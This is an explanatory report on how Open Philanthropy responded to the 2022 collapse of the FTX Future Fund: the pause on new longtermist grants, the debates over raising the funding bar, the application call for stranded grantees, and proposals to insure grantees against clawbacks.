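# Open Philanthropy's response to the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, 2022 to 2023

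## The two funders before November 2022 and the week FTX failed

FTX, an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies, failed over about ten days in November 2022, along with its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation. Since February, the foundation's Future Fund had promised well over $100 million to people working on pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI) and other issues that might determine humanity's long-term prospects. Many of them never received all the money. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the largest donor left in the field, had to work out quickly how the loss affected their own grants and whether to take on any of the Future Fund's.

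### Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy began as a project inside GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and became independent in 2017. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Its main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, now Meta. Alexander Berger, who was co-chief executive with Holden Karnofsky in 2022, wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) that Open Philanthropy recommends grants but does not ultimately control how Tuna and Moskovitz distribute their personal resources, though they pay close attention to its advice. It is therefore not quite a foundation, though newspapers often call it one.

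The organisation had close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some of them are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks today because the people who may live in later centuries could vastly outnumber those alive now and their lives matter as much. Longtermist donors mostly fund work to prevent catastrophes from which humanity might not recover, such as an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced AI.

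Open Philanthropy divided its giving into two portfolios. Global Health and Wellbeing covered global health, farm animal welfare, scientific research and some policy work. Longtermism covered biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, the growth of the effective altruism community, and risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy renamed the Longtermism portfolio Global Catastrophic Risks in 2023 because it considered AI and pandemics near-term dangers too.

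Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $650 million in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before. About 70% of all its funding through 2022 had gone to Global Health and Wellbeing and about 30% to longtermist work. The 30% figure cannot be used to calculate the longtermist total for 2022 alone, because it covers the whole period and longtermist spending was growing. Longtermist grants rose more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of longtermist programme staff only doubled. The team was therefore already short of staff before it had to review many more requests, and Berger later concluded that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly.

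### The Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, often told journalists that he had gone into finance only to give the money away. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) cites one estimate that had put his fortune at more than $22 billion. When the Future Fund opened, he explained it in longtermist terms in a tweet quoted in Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*. He wrote that billions of people are alive today, but trillions could live great lives later if the present generation leaves them a better world.

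*Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) launched the FTX Future Fund on 28 February 2022. Its team planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and thought they could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. That $1 billion was more than Open Philanthropy recommended across all its causes in 2022. Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, advised the fund.

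The Future Fund's staff treated the first year as a test of ways to give money away at scale. One of the two main ways they tried was an open call, which let anyone apply during the three weeks after the launch. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, about 4%. The staff later judged that the open call had gone somewhat worse than they had expected, and they had no plans to repeat it soon.

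The other was regranting, in which a funder gives budgets to other people and lets them choose the recipients. The staff argued in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* that large funders do not always know about the best opportunities, and that independent part-time grantmakers with their own contacts might find projects a central office would miss. They began with about 20 regrantors. By early April there were more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. More than 60 other people could recommend grants but had no budget. The fund's staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually answered within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they granted and how well they chose.

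Alongside these experiments, the staff made their own grants to projects they already knew about. By the end of June, the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments through the three channels, worth about $132 million in total.

| Channel | Grants and investments | Amount | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | about $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | about $390,000 |
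| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | about $2.9 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | about $500,000 |

The amounts do not add up exactly because of rounding. More than half the money went to the 25 grants that staff chose themselves, the least experimental part of the programme. The 41 grants of $500,000 or more totalled $109 million, while the other 221 totalled about $22 million. A donor could therefore have rescued many recipients for relatively little money, but replacing most of the dollars would have required new funding for a few dozen large projects.

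By June 2022, just under two thirds of the Future Fund's money had gone to three areas that Open Philanthropy also funded: effective altruism ($34 million), biorisk and recovery from catastrophe ($30 million), and AI ($20 million). The two funders also supported some of the same organisations. The rest of the Future Fund's money went to areas such as economic growth, forecasting and better public reasoning, and relations between great powers, where grantees could not assume that Open Philanthropy would be interested.

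### Money promised and money paid

All these figures are for grants the fund had agreed to make, whether or not it had paid them. Reporters did not always distinguish commitments from payments. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, described the $132 million as money the fund had "spent", although a student in the same article was still waiting for his grant when FTX collapsed.

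By 1 September the fund had committed more. Kahn gave the figure as $160 million, and some later accounts treat that whole sum as lost. It is not even certain whether the $160 million includes regrants. According to ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), a short item on a cryptocurrency news site, it covered only the staff's share, and regrantors had promised over $50 million more. But in June the fund had expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, and adding those to the $132 million gives a total close to $160 million, including regrants. ChainCatcher is a weak source, but it attributed its numbers to the fund's own published information, and either reading is possible.

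Whatever the total, recipients had received part of it before November, and intended recipients had declined another part. Our World in Data, a research group that publishes statistics on global problems, appeared on the fund's list with a grant of $7.5 million, but its trustees had turned the offer down after making their checks. The research organisation MITRE had also declined $485,000. Neither sum was paid out, and neither caused a budget shortfall.

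The only direct estimate of the shortfall comes from an anonymous person familiar with the matter, who told Bloomberg News that about $90 million in promised grants would never be paid (*Sam Bankman-Fried's Red Flags Were Seen in All Corners of His Empire*). Bloomberg did not publish a breakdown.

In October 2022 the FTX Foundation said that it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund, according to a New York Times article that Khaleej Times reprinted. The reporters could not tell how much of this had reached recipients and how much the foundation had set aside for later instalments. If both this $90 million and Bloomberg's $90 million for unpaid grants are right, and the foundation's figure means money paid, the fund's commitments came to about $180 million, which falls between the two possible totals for September. Subtracting Bloomberg's figure from those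 totals instead suggests that the fund had paid out between $70 million and $120 million, less whatever grantees had refused. *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (Gamboa, 2022) reported a larger figure of $190 million, but this includes other charities that Bankman-Fried and his fellow executives financed, so it cannot serve as a total for the Future Fund.

The unpaid part was probably near $90 million, based on one unnamed person's account, but the exact amount is unknown. Grantees who had been paid worried instead about having to return the money, because a bankrupt company's estate can sometimes demand it back.

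The fund could stop paying so abruptly because it had no endowment. Bankman-Fried had told the New York Times in October that his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing", and that he was not liquid enough for an endowment to make sense. Every instalment due in 2023 or 2024 depended on FTX and its owners still having money then. Tuna and Moskovitz had already put part of their wealth into foundations, where it could be used only for charity.

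### From 2 to 11 November

The trouble started at Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2022) alleged in its complaint against him that Alameda had borrowed billions of dollars from FTX, much of it customers' money. The collateral was mainly tokens that FTX and Bankman-Fried had issued, including one called FTT. FTX and Alameda together owned most of these tokens, so selling them in quantity would have driven down the price and left the loans without enough collateral.

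The SEC's complaint supplies most of the dates that follow.

- 2 November: the news website CoinDesk reported, from a balance sheet it had obtained, that Alameda held a large position in FTT.
- 6 November: the chief executive of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that Binance would sell its own FTT, then worth more than $500 million. Many FTX customers began to withdraw their funds.
- 7 November: Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter that FTX was fine and did not invest its clients' assets. He later deleted the message.
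- 8 November: FTX stopped all withdrawals and the price of FTT fell by about 80%. Binance signed a non-binding letter of intent to buy FTX.
- 9 November: Binance dropped the purchase. Bankman-Fried was looking for investors to cover a shortfall of about $8 billion.
- 10 November: Bankman-Fried apologised in public. Karnofsky published Open Philanthropy's first response, and a few hours later the Future Fund's team resigned.
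- 11 November: Bankman-Fried resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy. Alameda and about 130 affiliated companies were part of the filing, according to Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried out as FTX CEO as company files for bankruptcy*, and John J. Ray III took over as chief executive.

Accounts of the resignation differ by a day, probably because of time zones. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) dates it to Thursday 10 November, and Howcroft's report to 11 November. The resignation letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (2022), appeared on an effective altruism forum at 02:04 on 11 November, apparently in Universal Time, when it was still Thursday evening in the United States.

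In it Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had financed them. They thought the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. They gave grantees an email address and promised to answer questions as private individuals.

Karnofsky had posted less than four hours earlier, at 22:23 on the 10th in the same time zone, before the team's resignation was public and before the bankruptcy. He still discussed the end of FTX's giving as something that might happen. Even so, *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) announced an immediate pause on most of Open Philanthropy's new longtermist commitments.

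### Open Philanthropy's own losses

Karnofsky said that the funds Open Philanthropy directed were not invested in FTX or otherwise exposed to it. Berger later confirmed that Open Philanthropy had never received a donation from FTX, the Future Fund or anyone who worked there. In March 2023, Karnofsky added that he had heard accusations in 2018 that Bankman-Fried left people confused or misled. He said he had not spent much time looking into them, because Open Philanthropy had no relationship with Bankman-Fried or Alameda, and that he had heard nothing close to what came out later.

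It was nevertheless a bad year for Open Philanthropy to take on another funder's grantees, because the assets available to it lost almost half their value during 2022. The fall in Meta's share price caused much of the loss, though "by no means all" of it, according to Berger. By March 2024 the assets had recovered about half the loss, leaving them roughly 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

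Outsiders found it hard to tell how much money was left. Kahn cited an estimate of $6.8 billion for Moskovitz's fortune in the week of the collapse. Karnofsky had warned a few days before that such public estimates were substantially too low, partly because they left out assets already in foundations. He also thought that some people overestimated how much of the portfolio was in Meta shares. He did not publish a figure of his own, so grantees had little with which to check his statement that Open Philanthropy still expected to spend billions of dollars on longtermist work over the coming decades.

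Market conditions had forced Open Philanthropy to reduce its planned global health funding before FTX failed. It had tentatively planned to give $500 million in 2022 to charities that GiveWell recommends, but it changed its plans midway through the year. The final amount was $350 million, still a little more than the $300 million of 2021. In longtermist funding, Berger later acknowledged, the prospect of FTX's money had made resources look more abundant and lowered Open Philanthropy's standard for grants. He and his colleagues had expected the Future Fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars to the field, a forecast he called very wrong in hindsight.

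## The pause on new longtermist commitments

In a post on 10 November, Karnofsky announced a pause on most new commitments in all three of Open Philanthropy's longtermist programmes (AI risk, biosecurity and effective altruism community growth) and listed some exceptions. He and his colleagues needed time to decide how far to raise "the bar", meaning the lowest value for money at which they would make a grant. He hoped this would take about a month.

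| Type of grant or request | Treatment during the pause |
|---|---|
| Most new longtermist requests | A wait of a month or so |
| Urgent requests very likely to clear the new bar | Still open to funding, especially if small |
| Grants already promised | Payment as agreed |
| Core grantees facing costly disruption | Enough money to avoid it |
| Applications to existing open calls | Calls open by default, but most evaluation on hold |
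| Requests from FTX Foundation grantees in the three fields | Evaluation alongside other requests, with urgent ones still considered |
| Global Health and Wellbeing | No immediate change |

Karnofsky thought Open Philanthropy would probably fund many of the waiting applicants within three months. He did not define a core grantee or a costly disruption, so an organisation that relied on Open Philanthropy could not tell from the post alone whether its funding was safe. The hold on open calls mattered most to individuals and small projects because, according to Berger, they were the main applicants to the longtermist calls. They also probably had the least money in reserve, although the exception for small, urgent requests would have helped some of them.

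Open Philanthropy did record new AI grants that month. Its *Center for AI Safety* entry dates $5.16 million of general support to November 2022. The *Alignment Research Center* entry on the website of Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, gives the same month for a two-year grant of $1.25 million. Neither entry includes a day, and staff may have agreed to both grants before the 10th, so the grants are weak evidence of how generously Open Philanthropy applied its exceptions.

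### Three reasons for a higher bar

Karnofsky's first reason for the pause was that if the FTX Foundation stopped giving, its grantees would turn to Open Philanthropy. With more people asking for the same money, Open Philanthropy would have to fund a smaller percentage of requests, and some projects it would once have supported would get less or nothing.

The second was the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets. The third was that more people were doing longtermist work and Open Philanthropy was spending more on them each year, trends Karnofsky expected to continue.

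Only the first of these depended on FTX. Open Philanthropy would have needed to raise its bar for longtermist grants at some point even if the exchange had survived, though probably less steeply and with more warning. Karnofsky could not yet estimate the size of the change, and wrote that it might reduce support for a lot of projects or for relatively few.

### Why stop at all

Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmakers worked from general guidance about which requests to fund generously, which to consider carefully and which to reject. The bar had never been a number that someone could quickly adjust. Once the guidance was out of date, grantmakers had no agreed way to judge an ordinary request, which made it difficult to keep using the old bar until there was a new one.

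Open Philanthropy honours its grant commitments, so money promised in November under the old guidance would not have been available in January for a better project. If an applicant had some savings, a later grant could mostly make up for a month's delay. In practice, staff could still approve an urgent request during the pause if it would pass under almost any new standard. They postponed most other requests without rejecting them.

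Later figures allow a rough estimate of what was at stake. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, guessed that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grant money from the previous 18 months would have qualified under the new bar. Haydn Belfield, a reader who replied to him, counted $235 million in published longtermist grants since July 2021, or about $13 million a month. At that rate, each month at the old bar would have put about $6 million into grants that Open Philanthropy would soon consider too weak, while a complete stop would have delayed about $7 million a month of grants that it still wanted to make. Spending was very uneven, with ten grants making up more than half of Belfield's total, but these averages suggest that a short pause was reasonable and that a long one would have delayed a lot of worthwhile funding.

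Other funders have also slowed their grantmaking while they changed their rules. Beasley (2023) reported in *OSF will temporarily slow grantmaking as part of restructure* that Open Society Foundations would limit its grants from October 2023 to the end of February 2024 while it reorganised and laid off at least 40% of its staff. That five-month interruption was much longer than Open Philanthropy's, but grantees had more than two months' notice. Open Philanthropy's applicants had none, because its staff learned of FTX's collapse from news reports, like everyone else.

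### Whether to spend more or less

The morning after the post appeared, a forum user named Jakob replied to Karnofsky that Open Philanthropy should increase its longtermist spending "quite significantly" for about a year. As Jakob remembered it, Open Philanthropy had long said that a shortage of good projects ready for funding was holding back its longtermist grants. Now, he argued, there were plenty of projects that had already started work, had been vetted by people Open Philanthropy trusted, and had suddenly lost their funding. Supporting them until they found other donors might do a lot of good per dollar, and might take less checking than usual when grantmakers were very busy.

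Jakob also wanted Open Philanthropy to act as an "insurer of last resort". People whose funding disappears overnight may leave the field or choose safer projects next time. Others thinking of founding an organisation will notice what happened to them.

About four hours later, James Ozden disagreed. He argued that the Future Fund had chosen its grantees when money was abundant, so its approval did not show that a project would meet a higher bar. It was also unclear whether the funding gap would be temporary. Technology shares had fallen and Ozden expected one or two years of recession or slow growth, so a "bridge" could turn into years of support for projects that never found another donor. He thought donors should let the weakest fifth of the Future Fund's projects close if they were not worth funding, and suggested exit grants of about three months to help people move on to other work.

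Ozden's doubts about the vetting apply more to regrantors' proposals, which Future Fund staff had checked only quickly, than to the 25 large projects the staff had chosen themselves and presumably knew more about. Jakob's next suggestion would have used that knowledge. Open Philanthropy could ask the former Future Fund team which grants it was most enthusiastic about, and plan to fund those after any further checks the grants needed.

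By then Jakob agreed that the bar should rise somewhat, and the two positions were closer than they first looked. A funder can raise both its bar and its total spending. Suppose it has $100 million to give and $200 million in requests, and another donor's collapse brings in another $100 million in requests of similar quality. If it keeps to its budget, it can fund a third of the requests instead of half. If it brings forward $20 million from later years, it can fund 40%, so it spends more in total but still applies a stricter standard than before. Michael Dickens, another commenter, could therefore say that he agreed with Karnofsky about not rushing, Jakob about the supply of projects, and Ozden about the higher bar.

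How much spending to bring forward remained in dispute. The money was probably available. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that, according to public records, the Good Ventures Foundation had more than $3 billion in June 2020. The Future Fund's unpaid grants, perhaps $90 million, were about 3% of that, although the $3 billion figure was old and the foundation also funded global health work.

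Zachary Rudolph asked Open Philanthropy to quickly evaluate the organisations that had received most of their funding from the Future Fund, and to give emergency money to the most promising. He worried that otherwise their employees would take other jobs and be hard to replace, and that anyone who later tried to rebuild such an organisation would have to explain why the first one had failed. He compared his proposal to the wage subsidies that some governments paid during the COVID-19 pandemic to keep workers attached to their employers. In his original post, Karnofsky offered Future Fund grantees only the chance to compete with everyone else, but Open Philanthropy did open a separate programme for them.

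Will Aldred asked whether Open Philanthropy should move some of its global health money to longtermist work, now that the balance between the two had shifted abruptly. Jonathan Paulson asked whether it had moved money from longtermist work to global health when FTX's money arrived. Tyler Johnston looked at Open Philanthropy's grants database and found no sign that it had. Readers were evenly split on Aldred's idea, which had an agreement score of minus one after 50 votes.

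### If the bar will fall later

In reply to Karnofsky's post, David Denkenberger raised a different objection to the higher bar. He argued that if effective altruism kept attracting or producing billionaires, donors could justify spending as much as they had in 2022, or more, despite the loss of FTX. Jakob then generalized the argument, saying that a funder that can predict a lower bar in the future should probably lower its bar now.

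Suppose, for example, that the weakest grant a funder accepts this year does 10 units of good per $1,000, and that the funder expects to accept grants worth only 6 units next year. It is then turning down grants worth 9 units now to pay for grants worth 6 later, and would do better to move some of next year's money to this year. Doing so lowers this year's bar and raises next year's, so the funder should keep moving money until the two are equal.

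Invested savings grow, which changes the stopping point a little. If b is the bar and r is the yearly return after inflation, a funder that cares only about expected good should spend until

b(this year) = (1 + r) × expected b(next year).

With a return of 5%, this year's bar should be about 5% higher than the bar expected for next year. If the return is zero, the bar is a martingale, a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value. Jakob, who used that term, was unsure exactly which assumptions the result needs, such as indifference to risk, but thought it a reasonable place to start.

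The rule applies only to changes that a funder can foresee. Suppose that in October the funder saw a 90% chance that FTX's money would last, which would make the right bar 6, and a 10% chance that it would vanish, which would make the right bar 14. Ignoring returns, the best bar in October was the probability-weighted average of the two, or 6.8. When the money vanished, the right bar became 14, and the funder had no reason to expect it to fall again. Jakob also concluded that a large, unexpected shortfall still means the bar must rise.

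Denkenberger's argument therefore depends on a forecast of new donors, and the community had just made a badly wrong forecast of that kind. In January, by contrast, Karnofsky described a working assumption that good projects would multiply faster than Open Philanthropy's money over the next few years. If so, the funding bar would tend to rise, and Denkenberger's reasoning would favour raising it early and saving more.

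On 31 January 2023 Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked whether Open Philanthropy should spend at least its AI money within five to ten years, given that many people now expected very powerful AI sooner. Karnofsky replied in March that extra capital might be especially useful close to the arrival of such systems, when it would be clearer what to fund. He also wanted to keep some money in case AI took longer. He said faster spending could still be right if the grants just below the funding bar were good enough, but after looking through the ranked list he did not think they were. Ozden took a similar view of the Future Fund's weaker projects, although Karnofsky's list was mostly Open Philanthropy's own grants.

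### The end of the pause

Karnofsky announced on 30 January 2023 that the pause had stopped applying about a month earlier, once staff had enough guidance on the new bar. It had lasted about seven weeks, somewhat longer than he had hoped. Applicants who relied on his public posts waited 81 days to learn that it was over, and some may have unnecessarily put off applying in January. His only explanation for the delay was that the announcement had taken additional time to write.

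The delay also affected other donors. On the day of the original post, Rockwell Schwartz asked Open Philanthropy to share what it knew about new funding gaps before Giving Tuesday and the end of the year, when many people donate. Karnofsky did not publish any numbers until both had passed.

Grantmaking did not return to normal as soon as the pause ended. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *New roles on my team*, wrote that she began making technical AI safety grants in autumn 2022 and was soon working full-time on requests arising from the Future Fund's collapse. She dated the start of "a more normal program area" to about late January 2023. The programme was already short of staff. Beckstead, who had once run it with a small team, had left for another role in 2021, as had two colleagues. In October 2023 Cotra still thought that with more staff the programme could easily double its grants, which had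 been about $25 million in 2022. The shortage of people to read proposals probably caused delays for applicants in this field well after the formal pause.

Neither Karnofsky nor Berger published how many applicants waited, how long they waited or how many projects closed in the meantime. When a reader asked in January about organisations that now fell below the bar, Karnofsky said he expected to discontinue more grants than usual but would generally try to give grantees time to plan. The higher bar would have led to these cuts even without a pause.

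Applicants also had trouble finding money elsewhere. In a December 2022 forum discussion, *The EA Infrastructure Fund seems to have paused its grantmaking*, users reported that the fund, a smaller funder of community projects, had held up even grants it had approved. High Impact Engineers was approved for a grant in September, heard in the autumn that payments had stopped, and was still waiting after signing an agreement. The head of EA Funds, which includes the Infrastructure Fund, replied that it was still evaluating applications and paying grants, but more slowly than usual. One commenter suspected a different cause from that of Open Philanthropy's pause: the risk that FTX's creditors would make claims against the fund's parent organisation. The head of EA Funds suggested that people who had applied because of the FTX crash could also try Open Philanthropy's new programme for Future Fund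 grantees.

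## The call for applications from stranded grantees

On 16 November 2022, six days after Karnofsky announced the pause, Open Philanthropy invited people affected by the Future Fund's collapse to apply for money. Karnofsky had already said that these grantees could compete with other applicants. The invitation, *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, written by staff member Bastian Stern, gave them a separate application form, a target date for an answer and some allowance for the disruption, but did not promise to replace what they had lost.

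### Who could apply

Applicants had to work on biosecurity, AI risk or effective altruism community growth. The simplest case was a grantee still waiting for some or all of a promised grant. Stern also invited people who had received their money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors, and anyone else whose funding the collapse had disrupted. In the comments, readers asked about other situations, and staff encouraged nearly all of them to apply.

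| Applicant's situation | Open Philanthropy's answer |
|---|---|
| Promised money never arrived | Eligible |
| Expected a share of another grantee's Future Fund money | Eligible |
| Lost future funding but had plenty of savings | Eligible |
| Wanted to return money already received | Eligible, but with no settled policy |
| Did not want to pay employees with money from FTX | Eligible |
| Worked on global health or animal welfare | Staff had contacted some likely candidates; others could use the same form |

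People who had already received their money were the hardest to judge. Stern wrote that Open Philanthropy was not yet clear on how it would treat them and was unsure whether they could legally return the funds. Stern advised them to apply if in doubt, but not to assume they would get a grant.

One difficulty was judging what a grant would achieve if the applicant still had Future Fund money. Suppose a researcher has $100,000 from the Future Fund in the bank, sets it aside for FTX's creditors, and receives $100,000 from Open Philanthropy instead. The new grant saves the project if the researcher would otherwise have stopped work, but if the researcher would eventually have spent the original money, the research would have happened anyway and the grant mainly leaves the creditors $100,000 better off. Staff would have had to guess which was true, without favouring applicants merely for saying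 that they would never spend the money.

### The form and the timetable

The form was very short. An applicant named Vael described it in the comments after another reader asked how much time to spend improving an old proposal. The instructions were to write nothing new and to attach whatever the applicant had sent to the Future Fund. Applicants could describe the grant only in two boxes, one for under 20 words and one for under 150, and both were gone when Vael looked again. Vael guessed that staff would ask for details later.

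Reusing old proposals saved time for applicants who might also have been looking for a job or a lawyer. But those proposals had been written for a different funder, when money was plentiful. An applicant who could now manage with half the budget, or whose colleagues had already left, had little room to say so at first.

Staff gave priority to applicants who faced a deadline and looked very likely to clear the new bar. In doubtful cases they would try to answer by the applicant's deadline, or within six weeks if the request was not urgent. Stern warned that they might take longer while they reconsidered the bar. Karnofsky had hoped to settle the new bar by about 10 December, and six weeks from Stern's announcement was 28 December, so staff could expect to have new guidance before most answers to non-urgent requests were due. Someone with a borderline project and rent due in early December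 was in the worst position, because staff could not decide borderline cases until the new bar was set.

Three days before Open Philanthropy's call, the organisation Nonlinear had offered Future Fund grantees bridge funding of less than $10,000 (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). Nonlinear modelled the offer on Fast Grants, which had made quick awards for COVID-19 research, and its own application form took less than ten minutes. A grant of that size might pay one person's living costs for a month or two, but it could not keep a laboratory or a team going. Nonlinear had only a small budget, and when it stopped taking applications it sent people to Open Philanthropy and other funders.

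### The standard for a grant

Stern wrote that staff would judge these requests like any other longtermist application, by whether the grant was a cost-effective way to improve the long-term future. Because the bar was about to rise, some applications would fail, "possibly a sizeable fraction of them". But staff would consider the benefits of stability and continuity after such a sudden disruption.

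Open Philanthropy could instead have set up a rescue fund to honour the Future Fund's promises. Its staff would have needed to check only that each promise was genuine and how much was still unpaid, and many grantees could have had an answer within days. If Bloomberg's source was right, covering all the unpaid promises would have cost about $90 million. The fund would also have paid for the weaker projects that Ozden thought donors should let close.

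Under the rule that Stern described, a promise from the Future Fund did not entitle anyone to a grant, but the harm from breaking it could help an application. A simple way to write this is to fund a project if

(v + s) / c ≥ b,

where v is the good the project would do, s is the additional harm avoided by not interrupting it, c is the cost and b is the bar. Suppose the bar is 10 units of good per $1,000 and a project needs $100,000, so that it must be worth at least 1,000 units. A new project worth 900 units would fail. An existing project of the same quality would pass if closing it would also scatter a trained team, and if keeping the team together were worth another 150 units. A project worth only 500 units would almost certainly fail either way. Stern did not say how much weight stability would carry, so applicants could not do this calculation for themselves.

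Case-by-case review can take account of a particular team's disruption, but it does less to build the wider confidence that Jakob had in mind when he called for an "insurer of last resort". People deciding whether to found an organisation are more reassured by a promise made in advance than by a chance to apply after a donor fails. But if grantees expected Open Philanthropy to honour any failed donor's commitments, they would have less reason to ask whether a donor's money was sound. Individual review probably used the money better than a blanket rescue would have, although even successful applicants faced weeks of uncertainty.

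### Insurance against clawbacks

The first reader to comment on the call asked whether Open Philanthropy had considered covering grantees against clawbacks, which are demands from FTX's bankruptcy estate to return money they had already received. The reader thought a guarantee might be fairly cheap and would spare many people a stressful distraction, but might also make clawbacks more likely.

A staff member replied that, "for various reasons", Open Philanthropy did not expect to offer anything of the kind. The staff member later added that colleagues were still working out details and that people worried about clawbacks should apply anyway. Open Philanthropy did not explain its reasons in the discussion. Another commenter strongly suspected that the reasons were legal and that an explicit promise would be especially risky.

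*Insurance against FTX clawbacks*, a forum post by someone who was reviewing requests for Nonlinear, reported that many applicants had enough money in the bank but were afraid to spend it, which left them "practically destitute". The post described a hypothetical grantee, Amy, who has $20,000 from FTX and pays an insurer, Bill, $5,000 for cover. She can then spend the other $15,000, and if the estate recovers the grant, Bill pays the full $20,000. Bill makes money on average if the chance of a successful clawback is below 25%.

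One reader objected that the risks were correlated. If the estate recovered money from a few grantees, it would probably recover it from many. Suppose Bill insures 100 people like Amy, collects $500,000 in total, and each person has a 10% chance of a clawback. If the cases are independent, he can expect to pay about $200,000 and is unlikely to pay much more. If they all depend on the same legal question, he has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of owing $2 million, four times what he collected. Amy would need to trust that he could cover the difference. Tuna and Moskovitz could have covered it, but a wealthy guarantor creates a different problem.

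A commenter on Open Philanthropy's call explained how a guarantee meant to protect grantees could have brought them more demands from lawyers for FTX's estate. The commenter's example was a philosophy student who negligently breaks someone's leg. If the student is uninsured, suing is hardly worth the trouble, because the student cannot pay and could go bankrupt. If the student has insurance, the victim is more likely to sue and has less reason to accept a low settlement. Similarly, the estate's lawyers might have ignored a grantee who had already spent a small grant, but not if a billionaire's foundation was backing them.

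The same commenter still thought the proposal contained a good idea, because the alternative was more expensive. A funder that replaces a grant so that the recipient can set the original money aside pays the full amount whether or not a clawback happens. For a $100,000 grant with a 20% chance of a clawback, a guarantee would cost $20,000 on average, while replacement would cost $100,000. Even if the guarantee raised the chance of a clawback to 60%, its average cost would be $60,000, still less than replacement.

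That comparison holds for a single grantee who would otherwise need a new grant. A general guarantee would also have covered people willing to take the risk themselves and organisations that Open Philanthropy would not have funded. The Future Fund had paid out perhaps $70 million to $120 million. At a 20% risk, guaranteeing all of it would have cost $14 million to $24 million on average, and the whole sum in the worst case. Any guarantor would have carried that risk for two years, until the time limit on claims against grant recipients expired in November 2024 (Molly, 2024, *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*). Open Philanthropy's assets had just fallen by almost half, so refusing a general guarantee was reasonable. The case against guaranteeing a few strong projects is weaker, since Open Philanthropy could have limited both the number of grantees and the amount.

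Some people also thought it wrong to insure the money at all. One critic of the Amy and Bill proposal argued that unspent FTX money was stolen, so Amy should set it aside until she could return it, and not hope to keep it. A defender of the proposal answered that no court had yet ruled that the money was stolen, and that insurance would help FTX's victims because Bill would pay even if Amy had spent everything. The critic thought Amy need not wait for a court, since it already seemed overwhelmingly likely that Bankman-Fried had used customers' deposits.

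The commenter who had used the broken leg example tried to address such scruples by separating legal clawbacks from "moral" ones, in which a grantee feels obliged to return money that no court has demanded. An insurer could pay legal claims in full but only match what a grantee returned voluntarily. If a grantee returned $10,000 from their own savings, the insurer would add $10,000. Grantees would then be less tempted to be generous with the insurer's money.

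### The offer to other donors

Stern also invited other donors to get in touch if they wanted to support Open Philanthropy's effort or a separate one for the same grantees. For logistical reasons, staff would answer only people who thought there was a serious chance they would give more than $250,000. Stern later lowered the threshold to at least $100,000 and warned that earlier or larger donors might get priority if many people wrote.

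These donors could contribute to Open Philanthropy's effort or ask it to forward particular kinds of applications, with the applicants' permission. Stern acknowledged that a donor who contributed would be "effectively funging" Open Philanthropy, meaning that the donor's money would free Open Philanthropy's for something else. If a donor pays $200,000 towards a grant that Open Philanthropy would have made anyway, the grantee receives no more than it would have otherwise. Open Philanthropy has $200,000 more for other grants, and the donor has in effect paid for the weakest of those.

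Donors had more reason to ask for forwarded applications if they thought Open Philanthropy's new bar was too high than if they trusted its judgement, because they could then support projects that it was going to reject. Forwarding also helped applicants, who could reach several funders with one form.

Smaller donors had no part in the arrangement, although many of the stranded grants were small enough for them. The 221 grants of less than $500,000 that the Future Fund had made by June averaged about $100,000. Several people giving $20,000 each could have replaced a grant of that size, but Stern's team had no time to coordinate them. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published how many donors took up the offer or how much they gave.

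### Known results

About five months after the call, a reader asked in the comments whether it had led to any grants, and if so how many and for how much. Nobody replied. Later pages on Open Philanthropy's website show that it did make grants, but they do not give a total.

The only combined figure is for grants to individuals. Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 for the career transition plans of Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse, a sum it last updated in March 2024. It did not say how many people received money, but grants of $50,000 each would have supported about 15 people. The grants resemble the exit payments that Ozden had suggested for people whose projects were closing, but Open Philanthropy classed them as support for the community working on global catastrophic risks. It probably hoped to keep most of the recipients in the field.

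Open Philanthropy's ordinary programme of this kind recommended $6,759,767 from 2022 to 2024, according to its *Support for career development and transitions*. The grants to stranded individuals were about a ninth of that. They were less than 1% of the roughly $90 million that the Future Fund may have left unpaid, but much of that money was meant for organisations, whose grants Open Philanthropy listed on separate pages. On the page for a $350,000 grant to the University of Maryland, Open Philanthropy noted that the application was still open and that it might fund more people.

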